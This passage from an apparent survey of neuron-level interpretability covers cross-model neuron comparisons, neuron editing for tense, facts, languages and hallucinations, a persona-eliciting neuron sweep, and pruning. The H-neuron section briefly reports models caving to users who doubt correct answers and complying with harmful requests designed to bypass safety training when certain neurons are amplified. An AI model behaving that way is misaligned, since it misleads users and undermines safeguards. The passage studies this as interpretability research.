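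The copies were much more alike in the overall arrangement of their neurons. Gurnee and colleagues projected each neuron's output vector onto the vocabulary, which gives a score for every token, and looked at how the scores were distributed. Prediction neurons strongly promote a small set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, while suppression neurons strongly suppress a small set. From about the middle of GPT-2 medium onwards, prediction neurons became more common from layer to layer, until suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end. All five copies had this pattern, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters had largely the same one.

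Suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. The researchers suggest that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain, so that several prediction and suppression neurons together give a better-calibrated estimate. This explanation applies to many neurons and doesn't require any of them to have a counterpart elsewhere.

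### What changes with size

Larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, which would help explain the higher figure for GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues consider this explanation but leave it open. Something besides size, such as training data, must matter too, because Pythia-160M has as many layers as GPT-2 small, and equally wide ones, but less than a third of its share of universal neurons.

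In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) compared models of different sizes within one family, Meta's OPT, which ranges from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded only whether each neuron was active, so the analysis could run on a single graphics processor. In the early layers, many neurons never activated on a large and varied text collection. These "dead" neurons made up more than 70% of some layers in the largest model. Many of the remaining early neurons detected particular tokens or short token sequences (n-grams). Larger models had more dead neurons and more token detectors.

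Whether a neuron counts as dead depends on the text used. A neuron that fires on average once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million. If neurons in larger models are more specialized, some will seem dead because their concept is rare, and a larger sample would help separate these from neurons that never fire. The definition also relies on OPT's use of ReLU. The smoother activation functions in GPT-2 and Llama rarely output exactly zero, so counting dead neurons in those models would need a different rule.

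Voita and colleagues found neurons whose activity depends mostly or entirely on the position in the text. In smaller OPT models, sets of these neurons marked ranges of positions, while larger models handled position less explicitly. Gurnee and colleagues found similar neurons in the first three layers of GPT-2 medium. OPT and GPT-2 both add a learned vector for each position to the model's input. Llama encodes position inside attention instead, so it may have fewer of these neurons. Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in which of these two methods they use.

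### Gated neurons, experts and memory channels

A neuron in GPT-2 has one input direction and one output direction, so a single cosine describes how the two are related. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all neurons that fire very often in GPT-2 and Pythia have nearly opposite input and output directions, so they partly erase the signal that activated them. Most of these neurons lie in the first quarter of the model and have no close counterpart in other copies of the model.

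Gated neurons, such as those in Llama, have two lists of input weights, gᵢ and uᵢ, and an output vector vᵢ. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) classifies them by the cosines between the three. In one example, gᵢ detects that a verb is likely to come next, while uᵢ and vᵢ both point in the direction for "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens any "review" signal already in the residual stream. If vᵢ points the other way, the neuron weakens the signal. If vᵢ is perpendicular to both lists of input weights, the neuron adds something different from what it detected. This classification uses only weights, so it can compare even models that tokenize text differently.

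The paper also points out that reversing the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ reverses the sign of a gated neuron's activation but leaves its contribution to the residual stream unchanged. Two copies of a model could therefore have neurons that do exactly the same thing but whose activations have a correlation of −1. Gurnee and colleagues' formula, which takes the highest positive correlation, suits ungated GPT-2 but could miss about half of the counterparts in Llama. Wu and colleagues' version avoids this problem by using the absolute value of the correlation.

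In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many separate MLP blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token:

output = Σ pₑ × MLPₑ(x), summed over the chosen experts e

The weights pₑ also come from the router. A neuron in an expert that the router didn't select adds nothing at that token, however well the text matches the neuron's input weights. The activity of a neuron in an expert therefore depends on both its own weights and the router's selections, whereas in a dense model every neuron is computed at every token.

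*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) includes a mixture-of-experts model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The study compares the most influential 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks. In two of Google's Gemma models, at least 5% of these neurons were shared across tasks. In GPT-OSS-20B, the neurons for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, had almost no overlap with those for the other tasks. Routing may be the cause, since two tasks that use different experts can't share any expert neurons. But the models also differ in their training, and only PIQA had so little overlap. A better test would count overlap only within experts that both tasks use, and compare it with how much the tasks overlap in which experts they use.

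State-space models, such as Mamba (2023), replace attention with a memory that changes at each token. In a simplified form, one memory entry follows

sₜ = αₜ × sₜ₋₁ + βₜ × xₜ

Mamba's memory update resembles the memory cell of an LSTM, with αₜ controlling how much of the old content remains. The original Mamba has no separate MLP block, so a researcher must decide what to count as a neuron. The smallest version has 1,536 channels per layer with 16 memory entries each, which gives 1,536 neurons per layer if each channel counts as one and 24,576 if each memory entry does. The architecture treats both as distinct units, because it updates each entry and gates each channel separately. A statement such as "this concept takes 2% of the neurons" could therefore mean very different things for a Mamba model and a transformer.

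### Comparing which tasks share neurons

Researchers can compare models without matching their neurons by looking at relations within each model. For example, if arithmetic and code share many neurons in one model, researchers can check whether they also do in another. This comparison makes sense even if no neuron in one model has a counterpart in the other.

*Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) found an early version of the pattern within models. It ranked neurons by how well they predicted the answers to each task, and similar tasks had similar rankings. Disturbing the neurons that ranked highly for two film-review tasks also reduced accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets, much more than disturbing the neurons that ranked highly for unrelated tasks did.

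*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 46 tasks and six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, which engage different networks in the human brain. Each task consists of pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The researchers scored each MLP neuron at the last token before the answer by multiplying the change in its activation between the two questions by its gradient. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between two tasks' sets by intersection over union.

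The average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For sets of equal size, this means that tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons and tasks in different domains about 6%. The domains are only relatively separate, because tasks in different domains still overlap far more than two random sets would (about 0.05%), and two tasks in the same domain typically differ in over three quarters of their top neurons.

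To test whether the neurons matter, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on another task with those neurons set to the values they had on the alternative question.

| Domain of the neurons | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
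| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The numbers are in percentage points, averaged over task pairs and models. The intervention did not test neurons on the task used to select them, so reusing the same task does not explain the larger effects within a domain.

Similar vocabulary among tasks in a domain seems not to produce the full pattern by itself. GPT-2 has some representation of physical and social words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. It separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. Han and colleagues also controlled for similarity of meaning between prompts. Shared answer formats could still contribute. For example, many arithmetic tasks end in a number, and the scores come from the position just before the answer, where neurons that promote digits would be important.

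The pattern of neuron overlap between tasks was similar across the six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between pairs of models. Individual neurons were not matched across models. All six are dense transformers with gated MLPs, so this result doesn't show whether mixture-of-experts or state-space models would have the same pattern.

A neuron shared by two tasks may also function differently in each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility for attention heads, which may respond to different facts in different tasks or affect later components differently. A neuron's fixed output vector limits how much its immediate effect can vary, but later layers can use that vector in different ways.

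### Architecture or training?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its architecture, which makes it a useful test of these comparisons. If it also changes where a concept's neurons are, a difference between two models need not come from their architectures. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021), a follow-up to the four-model comparison, probed BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet for phrase boundaries before and after fine-tuning on several tasks. The table gives the probe's accuracy with the best and the worst 10% of neurons.

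| Fine-tuning | BERT best / worst | RoBERTa best / worst | XLNet best / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 / 92.3 | 94.8 / 92.5 | 94.2 / 92.3 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 94.3 / 92.3 | 94.0 / 82.2 | 93.0 / 33.3 |
| Sentiment (SST) | 94.3 / 91.9 | 94.1 / 60.7 | 93.8 / 39.7 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 94.4 / 91.9 | 94.4 / 89.1 | 93.8 / 72.4 |

Before fine-tuning, even the worst neurons in BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet carried most of the information. Afterwards, this was still true of BERT but much less so of XLNet. According to Sajjad and colleagues, the neurons for linguistic knowledge also moved to lower layers in RoBERTa and XLNet but stayed in higher layers in BERT.

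BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture and differ mainly in how they were trained. The accuracy of their worst neurons was almost the same before fine-tuning but differed by 31 points after fine-tuning on sentiment, a gap that architecture can't explain. The amount of fine-tuning probably matters too, since the paraphrase task has a few thousand training examples and the other two tasks have tens of thousands or more.

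A difference in what the two studies measure may explain why these results seem to contradict Wu and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning made the top layers less localized. Their score is a layer's average neuron-by-neuron similarity to other layers minus its average similarity to them as a whole, so it covers everything the layer represents. The probe detects only phrase boundaries. A top layer could spread its new task over many neurons while information about phrases remains in fewer of them.

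Other training choices have similar effects. Sajjad and colleagues describe a word-vector model that had neurons specialized for word frequency when trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. With dropout, the model spread the same information more redundantly across its neurons. *Sharing Matters* (2024) compared BLOOM, a multilingual model, with BLOOMZ, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. BLOOMZ seemed to have a higher proportion of neurons shared by all the languages tested.

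The main comparisons differ in how many of these influences they hold constant.

| Study | What differs between the models | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Durrani and colleagues (BERT and XLNet) | Training objective, data, random start | Depth, width, probing method |
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | Almost everything, including width | Probing method |
| Wu and colleagues | Architecture, objective, data, often size | Text used for the comparison |
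| Gurnee and colleagues | Random start | Architecture, size, data |
| Voita and colleagues | Depth and width | Model family, activation function |
| Han and colleagues | Family, data, size | Tasks, way of selecting neurons |

Of these studies, only the one by Gurnee and colleagues isolates a single influence, the random initialization. To isolate architecture, researchers would need to train several copies of two designs on the same data, compare the same kind of unit in both, and check whether neurons differ more between the designs than between copies of the same design. This would be expensive for large models but feasible at the size of GPT-2 small.

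Sajjad and colleagues list architecture design among the potential benefits of neuron analysis, but none of the applications they survey uses it to choose an architecture. Han and colleagues suggest that their results could inform mixture-of-experts models. They cite a model by AlKhamissi and colleagues whose design was inspired by neuroscience rather than by a comparison of neurons in language models. AlKhamissi and colleagues trained its experts to specialize like networks in the brain and found that the model kept its reasoning performance and became easier to interpret and steer.

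The clearest practical result is that BERT can be fine-tuned with the bottom six of its 12 layers frozen and lose little or no accuracy. Wu and colleagues tried this because they had noticed that fine-tuning changes lower layers least. Accuracy rose from 92.4% to 93.0% on sentiment and from 91.4% to 91.8% on question answering, and fell by 0.3 points or less on two other tasks. Freezing the top six layers instead was worse on all four. Freezing the bottom six also saved more than half of the computation for backpropagation. But the idea came from comparing whole layers with CKA, not from studying individual neurons.

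## Changing a model's behaviour through its neurons

Editing neurons is a more direct application than comparing architectures, which has had little practical use so far. If a few neurons make a model answer in the wrong language or invent facts, a developer could change their activations while the model runs, without retraining it. Such edits often change a model's behaviour, but it is harder to change only the intended behaviour, and to do so better than by editing randomly chosen neurons.

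### How an edit works

Most studies follow roughly the same procedure, though many leave out part of the last step:

1. Choose the neurons, for example with a probe, an attribution score or a comparison of firing rates.
2. Choose a fixed value for each neuron, or a factor by which to multiply its activation.
3. Run the model with the edit and measure the behaviour that should change.
4. Measure other behaviour to look for damage, and repeat the edit with random neurons.

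Fixing a neuron at a chosen value works like mean ablation, with that value in place of the average. If the chosen neurons all lie in one layer and the edit instead multiplies each of their activations by α, the residual stream x after that layer becomes

x′ = x + Σ (α − 1)hᵢvᵢ

The sum includes only the chosen neurons. The two edits differ most where a neuron is inactive. If its activation is 3 at one token and 0 at the next, doubling gives 6 and 0, so the edit has no effect at the second token. Fixing the neuron at 6 gives 6 and 6, which adds its output vector even in text unrelated to the concept. Haider and colleagues' edits, which apply only when an activation is within a certain range, are a more selective version of the first approach.

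*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) illustrates most of the procedure. The researchers looked for neurons associated with errors in individual fields of a citation, then multiplied their activations by zero, one half or a factor above one. As a control, they set the same number of random neurons to zero in five separate trials. The model had to write its citations as JSON, a structured text format, and its output was valid in 100% of cases with the selected neurons at zero, 99% with them amplified, and 97% with random neurons at zero. This check rules out the possibility that the model makes fewer false citations only because it can no longer write citations, but it wouldn't detect subtler damage, such as a loss of general knowledge.

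### Tense and topic

Bau and colleagues (2019) were among the first to control a language model's output through its neurons. In translation models, they found neurons with positive activations for present-tense verbs and negative activations for past-tense verbs. By changing these neurons during translation, they could switch the tense of the output. They also tried to change grammatical number and gender, but tense was easier to control. This may be because changing number or gender often requires changing several words. To make "the old neighbour" feminine in French, a model has to change the article, the adjective and the noun.

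Suau and colleagues used their expert units to steer the topic of GPT-2's text without retraining the model. They held the units that best detected a concept at their typical values for sentences containing it, and GPT-2 then wrote about that concept. Topics are a relatively easy target because many different continuations count as a success, whereas a factual prompt such as "The capital of France is" has only one correct answer.

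### Editing facts

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai and colleagues tried to control single facts in BERT through the "knowledge neurons" they had found there. They report that suppressing these neurons weakened the model's expression of a fact in fill-in-the-blank prompts and amplifying them strengthened it. The neurons also tended to be active on other text that expressed the same fact.

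In two preliminary case studies, they used the neurons to update facts and to erase them. To update a fact, they changed the output vector of each knowledge neuron:

vᵢ′ = vᵢ − λ₁e_old + λ₂e_new

Here e_old and e_new are the model's vectors for the old and new answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the change. When the neuron's activation is positive, it now pushes the output away from the old answer and towards the new one.

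This edit can work even if the neuron didn't store the old fact. Suppose a neuron detects questions about capitals and has a positive activation on "The capital of France is". If someone adds the vector for "Rome" to its output vector, the neuron will promote "Rome" on this prompt and on prompts about the capitals of Spain and Japan. A successful edit therefore shows that the neuron is active on the prompt and can influence the answer. To show that the neuron holds this specific fact, researchers would have to find that the edit leaves other facts unchanged and that editing equally active neurons works less well.

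Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a similar gap for whole layers. They used causal tracing, which disrupts the subject of a prompt with random noise and then restores the original activations in one place at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the right answer, the layer seems to carry the fact. But these results did not help predict which layer would be best to edit, and editing layers that seemed not to carry a fact could still change it. The study didn't test the neurons that Dai and colleagues selected, but it undermines the general argument that a successful edit confirms where a fact is stored.

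Niu and colleagues challenged the idea of knowledge neurons more directly in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024). They used the same editing methods to change grammatical patterns, such as whether a determiner agrees with its noun, which suggests that the methods don't pick out anything specific to factual knowledge. Edited facts also failed to carry over reliably to reversed and synonymous statements. For example, a model that has learned that Ottawa is no longer the capital of Canada should also change how it completes "Ottawa is the capital of". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store complex patterns, but that these patterns don't amount to knowledge.

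None of these objections denies that changing a few neurons can make an answer more or less likely. But the claim that each fact is stored in its own few neurons does not hold in its original form. Two other findings also count against it. Balogh found that the same eight neurons came up for nearly every factual prompt in GPT-2 Small, and Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons for related concepts. Dai and colleagues themselves left open whether a model can use the stored knowledge for reasoning. For example, an edit that changes the word in the blank might not change the answer to "Which river runs through the capital of France?"

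### Language neurons

A language is a broader target than a fact, because it affects almost every word. In 2024, Tang and colleagues introduced LAPE (language activation probability entropy), the measure that Yin and colleagues later tried on programming languages. It starts with the share of tokens in each language on which a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires on 18% of French tokens, 1% of German tokens and 1% of Chinese tokens. Dividing each rate by their sum gives shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the entropy of these shares is

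H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ = 0.39

If the neuron fired equally often in all three languages, each share would be one third and the entropy would be 1.10. A low entropy means the neuron fires mostly in one or a few languages. The shares don't reflect how often the neuron fires overall, so rates of 0.018%, 0.001% and 0.001% would give the same entropy. LAPE therefore also requires a minimum firing rate.

Tang and colleagues found that switching off a language's neurons damaged the model's performance in that language much more than in others. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites several other studies in which deactivating language neurons seriously impaired a model's multilingual abilities.

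This raised the hope that activating a language's neurons more strongly would help models with languages that have little training data. Mondal and colleagues tested this in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025). They identified the neurons with existing methods, changed their activations in several ways, and measured how accurately the models judged whether one sentence implies another and answered questions about a text. In these languages, accuracy improved by less than one percentage point overall. The neurons may mainly affect which language the model processes or writes, in which case strengthening them would not supply the vocabulary and reasoning that the model failed to learn.

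*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) is more optimistic about a different group of neurons, which move activations between regions used by particular languages and a region the languages share. Many of these neurons are not specific to one language. The paper argues that they are essential for reasoning and central to transfer between languages. This is consistent with the result of Mondal and colleagues, because removing a neuron can ruin a task even if amplifying it doesn't help.

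For programming languages, Yin and colleagues did use random neurons as a control when testing their score, which combines activations with gradients. The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved in each language, with up to three attempts per problem.

| Language | Neurons set to zero | Unchanged model | Its own neurons at zero | Random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
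| C++ | 2,290 | 47.6 | 6.7 | 31.1 |
| Java | 1,008 | 49.4 | 27.4 | 51.2 |
| Python | 4,656 | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Go | 315 | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9 | 23.2 | 40.2 |

In every language, intervening on the selected neurons reduced the model's ability far more than intervening on random ones. The result was strongest for Go, where intervening on 315 selected neurons removed most of the model's ability, while intervening on random neurons had almost no effect. For C++, intervening on random neurons also caused a substantial part of the damage, so comparing only with the unchanged model would have exaggerated how special the selected neurons are.

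Neurons selected for one programming language can also affect another. Setting the Python neurons to zero lowered the JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%, a larger drop than removing JavaScript's own neurons caused. Setting random neurons to zero lowered it only to 37.2%. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, however, removing the Python neurons barely affected JavaScript, so the overlap is a property of the first model rather than of the two languages.

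Yin and colleagues first tested LAPE on code without a random control, which makes their criticism of LAPE less certain. Removing LAPE's 2,752 supposed Python neurons lowered the JavaScript score to 26.0%, but in the later experiment, removing 2,290 random neurons lowered it to 25.0%. The earlier drop could therefore be damage that removing many other sets of neurons would also cause. The effect also varies greatly between random sets, since removing a set of 4,656 harmed JavaScript much less than removing the set of 2,290. A good control would need many random sets, preferably with the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set.

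### Hallucination neurons

Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact. An edit that prevented them would be more useful than most, and in 2025 a small set of neurons seemed to offer one. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that contribute more when a model gives a false answer. They put trivia questions to six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and sampled ten answers to each question. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly without admitting uncertainty. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its MLP block's output:

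CETTᵢ = ‖hᵢvᵢ‖ / ‖h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector. If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.5 and the whole block adds one of length 10, the neuron's score is 0.05. The score has no sign, so it treats a neuron's positive and negative poles alike.

The researchers averaged each neuron's scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over the remaining tokens. They trained an L1-regularized linear probe to distinguish the tokens of false answers from everything else. This design excludes neurons that are active whenever the model gives an answer, true or false. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons". These made up at most 0.035% of each model's neurons, with about 160 in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and about nine in Llama 3.1 8B.

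On new trivia questions, with equal numbers of true and false answers, classifiers using the H-neurons distinguished true from false answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. The advantage usually held for biomedical questions and for questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, but for Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on invented things was only 43%, which is worse than guessing. Classifiers trained on chat models also worked on the base models they were built from, so the pattern seems to arise before a model learns to follow instructions.

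Gao, Chen and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They didn't mainly test whether the models made fewer factual errors. Instead, they tested whether the models were too compliant in four situations:

- A question has a false premise, such as asking for the colour of a cat's feathers.
- The prompt contains false information that contradicts what the model knows.
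- The user doubts a correct answer.
- The user asks for something harmful in a way designed to get around the model's safety training.

Compliance generally rose with the factor, by an average of about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. Going by these averages, switching the neurons off would reduce compliance by only two or three points. Some curves went both up and down. In the smallest model, for example, the tendency to give in to a doubtful user rose and then fell. Researchers have also reported neurons linked to refusals and other safety behaviour.

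These results don't show that H-neurons have a special role in compliance, because the researchers compared them with random neurons only for detection, not in the scaling experiments. Tripling the activations of other influential neurons might also make a model less careful. Compliance also isn't always a fault, since a model should follow the prompt over its own knowledge when the information comes from a novel or a newer report, though not when it is a trick. Gao, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough for effective control, because it can make a model less helpful.

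Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated much of the study with Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Detection worked again. Using only eight neurons, they could distinguish Gemma's false biomedical answers from true ones with an AUROC of 0.97, but the AUROC was only 0.63 for a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. The effects of editing were much smaller. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

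| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-neurons at zero | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Cavus and colleagues interpret this as confirmation that H-neurons have a causal effect, because removing them made a statistically significant difference. But their test compared the model without H-neurons to the unchanged model, not to a model with random neurons removed. In Gemma, removing random neurons from the same layers caused a 1.4-point drop, compared with 2.4 points for H-neurons, so the effect specific to H-neurons may be only about one point.

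Another problem is that switching off H-neurons made both models less accurate. If these neurons caused false answers, switching them off should make the models more accurate. The models may have refused to answer more often, which the scoring counted as an error. That would be an improvement if they would have got the refused questions wrong. The edit may also have caused general damage, which Cavus and colleagues say they can't rule out because they did not test other abilities.

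They also tested whether the probe had found a unique set of neurons. Of the 22 H-neurons it selected for Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set. When they repeated the selection on random resamples of the trivia data, pairs of selections had an average intersection over union of 0.47, so two selections of ten would typically share six or seven neurons. A probe with an L2 penalty ranked the neurons very differently, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question. Such variation is expected with an L1 penalty when neurons are highly correlated. The H-neurons are therefore better seen as samples from a larger group of correlated neurons, and switching off only the sampled ones may leave most of the signal in place.

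The signal also depends on the kind of question. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors for six subjects in each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.78 on the subject used for training and 0.56 on the others, where guessing would score 0.5. However, the six subjects included judging the sentiment of financial news, moral questions and finding security flaws in code. A wrong answer to one of these is not necessarily an invented fact. This may explain why transfer was much worse than in the other two studies, which used only short factual questions. In Cavus and colleagues' experiments, a detector trained on trivia reached 0.87 on biomedical questions.

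In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked whether neurons that predict hallucinations can also be used to prevent them. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of medical questions. Their probe predicted hallucinations from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86. Carefully selected neurons predicted better than random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50. In the medical model BioMistral, 500 random neurons from one layer scored 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best probe and 0.769 for all the neurons in the layer.

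The researchers then tried to reduce hallucinations in all 16 combinations of model and question set by editing the neurons with the highest CETT scores. They compared this with editing random neurons and with an edit of zero strength. Editing the selected neurons was not meaningfully better than editing random ones, and none of the edits reliably controlled hallucinations.

A likely reason is that the probe detects how much information the model has about the subject. A model could represent its lack of information about a drug in hundreds of neurons, which would make its errors easy to predict. But changing those neurons can't provide the missing fact. At best, it could make the model answer "I don't know", which would still be useful in medicine. An experiment could test whether neuron edits do this by counting "I don't know" answers separately from wrong ones.

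### Pushing every neuron in turn

All these studies select neurons before editing them, so they can only find effects in the neurons they select. A sweep published in October 2026 instead covered all 442,368 of a model's MLP neurons. Each neuron was pushed separately, once up and once down, and the model was asked "Who are you?" each time. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (3.9%) described the model as someone or something other than an AI, and another 35,074 were off topic.

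Each neuron can account for at most two of these replies, so between 17,110 and 34,220 neurons produced a persona, or 3.9% to 7.7% of all the neurons in the model. The sweep can reveal effects that nobody would have thought to look for, and it shows that changing a single neuron can alter how a model describes itself.

It also provides a baseline for judging other claims. Suppose a researcher picks 20 neurons because they seem related to identity, pushes each one in one direction, and finds that one of them makes the model claim to be a pirate. If 3.9% of pushes produce a persona, 20 random pushes would produce at least one about 55% of the time. The pirate persona would therefore be very weak evidence that the researcher had found the neurons for identity.

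The sweep can't show that a neuron represents a persona in normal use. For example, pushing Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron hard enough might make a model introduce itself as John, although the neuron normally has nothing to do with the model's identity. To test whether a neuron represents a persona, researchers could limit each push to activations that the neuron reaches on ordinary text and check whether the same persona appears in answers to other questions.

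Another important comparison would be with random directions, because any sufficiently large disturbance of the residual stream might lead to strange replies. If random vectors of the same length produced personas just as often, we would learn little about neurons from the result. The number of personas also depends on how accurately the replies were sorted. Mislabelling 1% of the other replies as personas would add about 8,500 false cases. Pushing neurons one at a time also can't find behaviour that requires several neurons together.

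### Edits compared with other methods

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour:

x′ = x + c·d

Here d is the direction and c is the strength. A common choice for d is the difference in means. A neuron edit also adds a vector to the residual stream, but that vector must be a combination of the selected neurons' output vectors. If many neurons carry a concept weakly, a steering vector can include them all, while an edit of a few neurons misses most of them.

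This suggests that steering vectors should work better for a distributed signal such as hallucination. Vankadaru and colleagues tested two alongside their neuron edits: the difference in means between false and correct answers, and the direction along which the activations varied most. Neither reliably reduced hallucinations. The failure therefore can't be due only to editing individual neurons, and it fits the explanation that the model lacks the facts it would need.

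Fine-tuning can add information a model lacks. Yin and colleagues used their language-specific neurons to choose which parts of Llama 3.1 8B to fine-tune, and compared this with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small number of added weights. After training on Python, the neuron-guided model solved 46% of Python problems, while the LoRA model solved 42% and the original model 36%. Across the five programming languages, training on one language lowered performance in the others by an average of 2.6% with the guided method and 7.0% with LoRA. LoRA did better on JavaScript, raising the score from 38% to 52%, while the guided method raised it to 44%.

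The scores are all multiples of two percentage points, which suggests about 50 test problems per language. The advantage in Python would then come from just two problems. The method also trains all the weights in any module that contains a selected neuron, so it changes more than the selected neurons. Comparing it with training randomly chosen modules of the same size would show whether using neurons to select the modules helps.

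Prompting is the simplest alternative, and it needs no access to a model's activations. Gao, Chen and colleagues didn't test whether an instruction to question false premises would reduce compliance as much as suppressing the H-neurons. Since suppression had an effect of only a few percentage points on average, a single sentence in the prompt might well do better. Measurements of neurons can also guide prompting. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns* measures which neurons languages share and uses the result to choose a "bridge" language for prompting a model in a low-resource language, without changing the neurons.

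## Removing neurons to shrink, speed up or adapt a model

Pruning neurons, unlike editing activations, makes a model smaller and reduces the compute needed to run it. Developers usually want to preserve as much of the model's ability as possible rather than change a particular behaviour. A method that shows what each neuron does might also show which ones can be removed with little loss, but the most widely used pruning methods ignore what neurons respond to.

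### What a deleted neuron saves

Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights, so deleting a quarter of the model's 458,752 neurons removes about 1.41 billion weights, or 17.5% of the total. At two bytes per weight, this frees 2.8 gigabytes of memory. Each layer's MLP block then has 10,752 neurons instead of 14,336. Its matrices are smaller but still ordinary, so it runs faster on any graphics processor. Setting the neurons to zero, as in an ablation, would save no memory or time, because the processor would still multiply by the zeros.

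The alternative is to remove single weights wherever they seem unimportant. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives two common scores for a weight Wᵢⱼ:

magnitude score = |Wᵢⱼ|

Wanda score = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

Here ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall size of the weight's input on sample text. A weight of 0.1 with an input of size 50 has a Wanda score of 5, and a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 2 has a score of 1. Wanda would keep the smaller weight, while magnitude pruning would keep the larger one.

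According to *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), one such method can remove more than half of the weights in OPT and Llama models without retraining. But the weight matrices keep their shape, with zeros scattered through them, so they run faster only with hardware and software that can skip the zeros. According to *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), removing regular blocks instead compresses a model less but makes it substantially faster on graphics processors.

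### The claim that 85% of neurons are redundant

An often-cited estimate of how many neurons a model can spare comes from Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*. They studied BERT and XLNet, and their neurons were the 9,984 coordinates of each model's layer outputs. To find neurons that carry similar information, they recorded the activations on about 44,000 tokens and computed a distance between every pair:

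distance(i, j) = 1 − |ρᵢⱼ|

ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two neurons' activations. An algorithm then merged the closest neurons into groups until the groups were too far apart. The researchers kept one random neuron from each group and trained classifiers on the remaining neurons for 11 tasks. Average accuracy did not fall when they left out 85% of BERT's neurons or 92% of XLNet's.

These neurons weren't close copies of one another. The distance limit was 0.7, so neurons with a correlation of only about 0.3 could be grouped together, and at that correlation one neuron explains only 9% of another's variation. The result therefore shows mainly that the classifiers didn't need most of the information. At a stricter limit of 0.3, about 95% of the groups contained neurons from only one layer or from neighbouring layers. The residual stream partly explains the matches between neighbouring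 layers.

The study also removed these neurons only from the input to a classifier, and BERT and XLNet kept all their weights. Deleting 85% of the residual stream's coordinates from a model that generates text would be a far more drastic change, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model would still work.

Dalvi and colleagues also developed a procedure for making classifiers more efficient:

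1. Find the lowest layer at which a classifier does nearly as well as with all layers, and don't run the layers above it.
2. Group the remaining neurons by correlation and keep one from each group.
3. Rank these neurons with an elastic-net probe and keep the smallest set that is accurate enough.

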